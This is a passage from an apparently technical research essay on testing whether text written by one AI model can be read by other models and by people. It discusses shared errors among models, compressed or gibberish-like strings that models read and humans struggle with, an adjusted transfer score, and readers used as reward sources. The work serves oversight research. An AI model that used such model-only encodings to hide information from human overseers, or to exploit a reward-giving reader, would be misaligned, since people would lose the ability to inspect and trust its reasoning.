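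Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they shared neither developer nor architecture. Faulty answer keys may explain part of that last result. Where the key is wrong, two accurate models will both give the right answer and be counted as sharing an error.

These errors weaken one argument for using several readers, although they are errors about facts and don't show that the models share habits of wording. Sullivan and Koller averaged over readers from three families because three separately trained models are very unlikely to have drifted to the same place. That is convincing for drift caused by the accidents of separate training runs, but less so for a habit that all three picked up from the same web pages. Suppose each reader has a one in ten chance of sharing a habit with the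 writer. If the chances are independent, all three share it one time in a thousand, but if the habit comes from a common source, so that either all of them have it or none do, all three share it one time in ten.

Shared errors can also affect grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, it overrated less accurate models because it shared some of their mistakes and counted them as correct. The effect was strongest for models from the same developer. A model that checks whether a textual state is true could likewise miss mistakes it shares with the writer, especially if it has to rely on its own knowledge.

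### Text that models can use and people struggle with

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for strings that look like gibberish but still convey information to a model. They shuffled the words of a sentence, inserted exclamation marks, and then changed one token at a time. They kept the changes that made two models, Mistral and Vicuna, most likely to translate the string back into the original sentence. An arithmetic problem about starfish became a jumble of word fragments and computer code that still contained "starfish" and "arms".

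Five other models, which had played no part in the search, then answered ordinary questions about the strings. On questions about made-up entities, which they couldn't answer from memory, they scored 80% on average, compared with 98% with the original sentences and 54% with the shuffled words from which the search began. On simple arithmetic problems, they scored 54% with the strings, 88% with the original sentences and 27% with the shuffled words. Duan and colleagues did not test people. Since many content words survive, a patient person might do better than the strings' appearance suggests. The models seem to work in much the same way, ignoring the irrelevant tokens and inferring a meaning from the rest.

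In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested people as well as a model. They told a model to compress a text as far as possible for another model to read, allowed it to use any language, symbol or emoji, and called the result BabelTele. University students answered questions about ten long passages less accurately from the BabelTele versions than from the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the BabelTele versions, remained highly accurate.

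Models from other families could also read such texts without training. On 214 questions, five models lost at most about 4 percentage points when they read GPT-5.4's compressed passages in place of the originals. With Kimi's compressed passages, models from other families lost 18 to 25 points. Kimi did no better with its own passages, losing 24 points, so a private code is an unlikely explanation. Kimi had more probably dropped information or expressed it badly. (Each reader's score is compared only with its score on the full passage, so these figures don't show how much it would have got right with no passage at all.)

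BabelTele also need not be a code shared by all models. In the published example, a summary of a Chinese court judgment, Greek letters introduced at the top stand for the parties. The rest mixes Chinese legal terms with English abbreviations, symbols and emoji. Most of the words have their ordinary meanings, but they come from more languages than a typical student knows. A bilingual lawyer could probably work through it in an hour. So when models can read a text that people can't, the models may share a non-plain regularity with the writer, or the people may lack the knowledge or time needed to read it.

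### What each reader shares with the writer

The less a reader shares with the writer, the more its success rules out.

| Outside reader | What it shares with the writer | What its success rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same base and training, another seed | Almost everything except chance events in training | A code peculiar to one training run | Habits that this training always produces, or habits of the base model |
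| Another fine-tune of the same base | Pretrained weights | Habits that come only from the writer's own fine-tuning | Habits of the base model |
| Another model family | Much of the same web text, and perhaps some training data written by the same models | Habits peculiar to one base model | Habits common to many language models |
| People | The language and general knowledge | Habits that only models have | Plain meaning, or cues of style that people notice |

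Background knowledge could explain success in every row, so each reader also needs a test without the text.

Using runs of the same model with different seeds as readers is the weakest check, because training can push them all the same way. For example, Qwen runs could follow one another's reasoning much better after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, but there was almost no difference for readers from other model families. The Qwen readers had also become better at the task, which may explain some of their improvement.

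The ranking is only approximate. In Tang and colleagues' OLMo models, a preference passed on slightly more strongly between models with the same training text but different starting weights (a median gain of 3.4 points) than between models with the same starting weights but different text (2.1 points). Two model families trained on the same web pages may therefore have more in common than you would expect from their names. They have even more in common if one has trained on the other's outputs.

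Human readers also differ in how independent they are. Sullivan and Koller mention "Claudish", a nickname for the idiosyncratic style of Anthropic's Claude models, and give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. A programmer who works with Claude every day might not notice the odd phrasing, while a newcomer would probably have to guess what it means. Experimenters should therefore record how much each participant has used models from the writer's family.

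A result from one type of reader is most informative when compared with a result from another. If another fine-tune of the same base model succeeds and a model from a different family fails, the text may depend on habits of the base model. But the model from the different family may simply be worse at the task, and the ranking isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Allowing for a weak reader

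To find out what a reader is capable of, experimenters can give it a *reference text*, which people write about the same case in ordinary language. The *adjusted transfer score* is the share of the reference text's benefit that the reader also gets from the textual state. If $A$ is the reader's accuracy with each kind of text,

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{A_{\text{state}} - A_{\text{shuffled}}}{A_{\text{reference}} - A_{\text{shuffled}}}.$$

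A score of 0 means the state helped the reader no more than a text about another case did, and a score of 1 means it helped as much as the reference text. The reference text shows that the reader can use a plain text when given one. The true claims in Dingeto's test served the same purpose, since the second reconstructor still relied on them.

Duan and colleagues' results show why the adjustment matters. On the arithmetic problems, Llama-3-8B scored 50% with the unnatural strings and Gemma-2-9B scored 41%, which suggests that the strings were about equally clear to both. But Llama scored only 58% with the original sentences, while Gemma scored 97%. Using the shuffled words as the baseline (18% and 21%), Llama recovered 80% of the possible benefit and Gemma 26%. Llama could use nearly everything in the strings that it could have used in plain English, and its low score mostly reflects weak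 arithmetic. (That baseline is stricter than a text about another case, because the shuffled words come from the right sentence.)

The following numbers are invented. A model from another family and a group of people predict pupils' answers from three kinds of text.

| Reader | Shuffled text | Textual state | Reference text | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model family | 30% | 60% | 80% | 30/50 = 60% |
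| People | 30% | 45% | 75% | 15/45 = 33% |

People did nearly as well as the model with the reference text, so they can do the task and understand ordinary writing about it. Their low score with the textual state must have something to do with that text. They apparently learned something from it, since they did better with it than with a shuffled one. But the model got a much larger share of the possible benefit, either because it shares habits of wording with the writer or because the text is too dense or technical for these readers.

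In the next test, a person who knows the subject rewrites each state in ordinary sentences, without seeing the pupil's later answers. New human and model readers then use the rewritten version. If people's score rises towards 60% and the model's stays the same, the original style was the obstacle for people. If the model's score falls towards 33% and people's stays the same, the model was probably relying on something in the wording that the rewriter didn't recognise as meaning. Leaving out facts would cause the same drop, so a second person should check that the rewrite keeps every claim in the original.

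Two checks on the original numbers are worthwhile before anyone commissions the rewriting. The first is each reader's accuracy with no text, because a text about the wrong pupil can mislead a reader who trusts it. If people with no text scored 40%, the state would have added only 5 points, 14% of the 35 that the reference text added. The second is sample size, because with 200 independent answers in each condition, the 27-point gap between the adjusted scores would have a standard error of about 12 points and could still be mostly luck.

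The score also depends on the reference text. Its author should see the same record as the state's writer and keep to a similar length. Otherwise a state could score low just for being short, or above 1 because the reference author missed something. Technical language can also distort the score. If the state says that White is in zugzwang and the reference text explains the position in everyday words, a chess beginner will do much better with the reference text. The state will then seem to be in code, although any club player could read it. Testing club players as well, or adding a second reference text written for experts, would reveal the problem.

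The adjusted score becomes unstable when a reader gains little from the reference text. If a small model scores 30% with shuffled text and 32% with the reference text, its adjusted score rises by 50 percentage points for each additional question in a hundred that it answers correctly with the textual state. Such a reader can't do the task whichever text it is given, and experimenters should replace it.

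A larger model isn't always a better reader. Zhu and colleagues gave Gemini's BabelTele texts to five Qwen models. The one with 27 billion parameters kept 88% of its original accuracy, and the one with 397 billion kept 85%. Time to think may also matter. On average, DeepSeek wrote 473 tokens of reasoning before answering from the original passages and 2,493 before answering from Kimi's compressed versions, whereas a person limited to 45 seconds per text can't take extra time for the harder ones.

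The choice of reader matters less for comparing writers than for measuring how much of a text's information is in its plain reading. The rankings from Roytburg and colleagues' two weak readers, for instance, had an average correlation of 0.90. An imperfect reader is often good enough to tell which of two writers is easier to follow, but measuring how much information is in the plain reading requires a reader that scores high on the reference text.

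### Readers that supply the reward

Rewarding the writer for a second reader's accuracy can make states more readable, but that reader's score then no longer counts as independent evidence, because training favours any wording that raises it, including odd strings that only this reader responds to. With one speaker in Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game, the rewarded listener's score rose while people's score fell.

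Training loss can also fall without anything becoming more readable. In one of Dingeto's experiments, predictors attached to a small language model were trained to detect which of 512 chosen words were present. Their training loss became very low, but a fresh probe, fitted after training, could read none of the words from the model's activations. Each word was rare, so the predictors had achieved a low loss by always answering "absent". After Dingeto changed the loss to give rare words more weight, fresh probes could detect them reliably. All of Dingeto's published figures on whether content is readable come from fresh probes, because predictors that train with a model can adapt to it.

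Rewarding a writer for its success with many frozen readers, as Wang and colleagues did with thirty listeners, makes it harder for the writer to exploit any one of them. But the final evidence has to come from readers that never influenced the writer. These readers should also differ enough from the training readers not to share their weaknesses. If a Llama model supplies the reward, another Llama fine-tune is a poor choice for the final test, because a string that exploits the first may well exploit the second.

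A reader can influence the writer without supplying any reward. Suppose a team saves 20 versions of a writer during training, tests them all on the same held-out reader and publishes the best. If every version really has an adjusted score of 60% and the measurement error is 5 points, the best will appear to score about 69%. The team may also have picked the version whose quirks best suit that reader. It needs one group of readers for the reward, another for choosing between versions and a third for testing only the final writer. People are the most expensive readers to recruit and share the least with the writer, so it makes sense to keep some of them for the final test.
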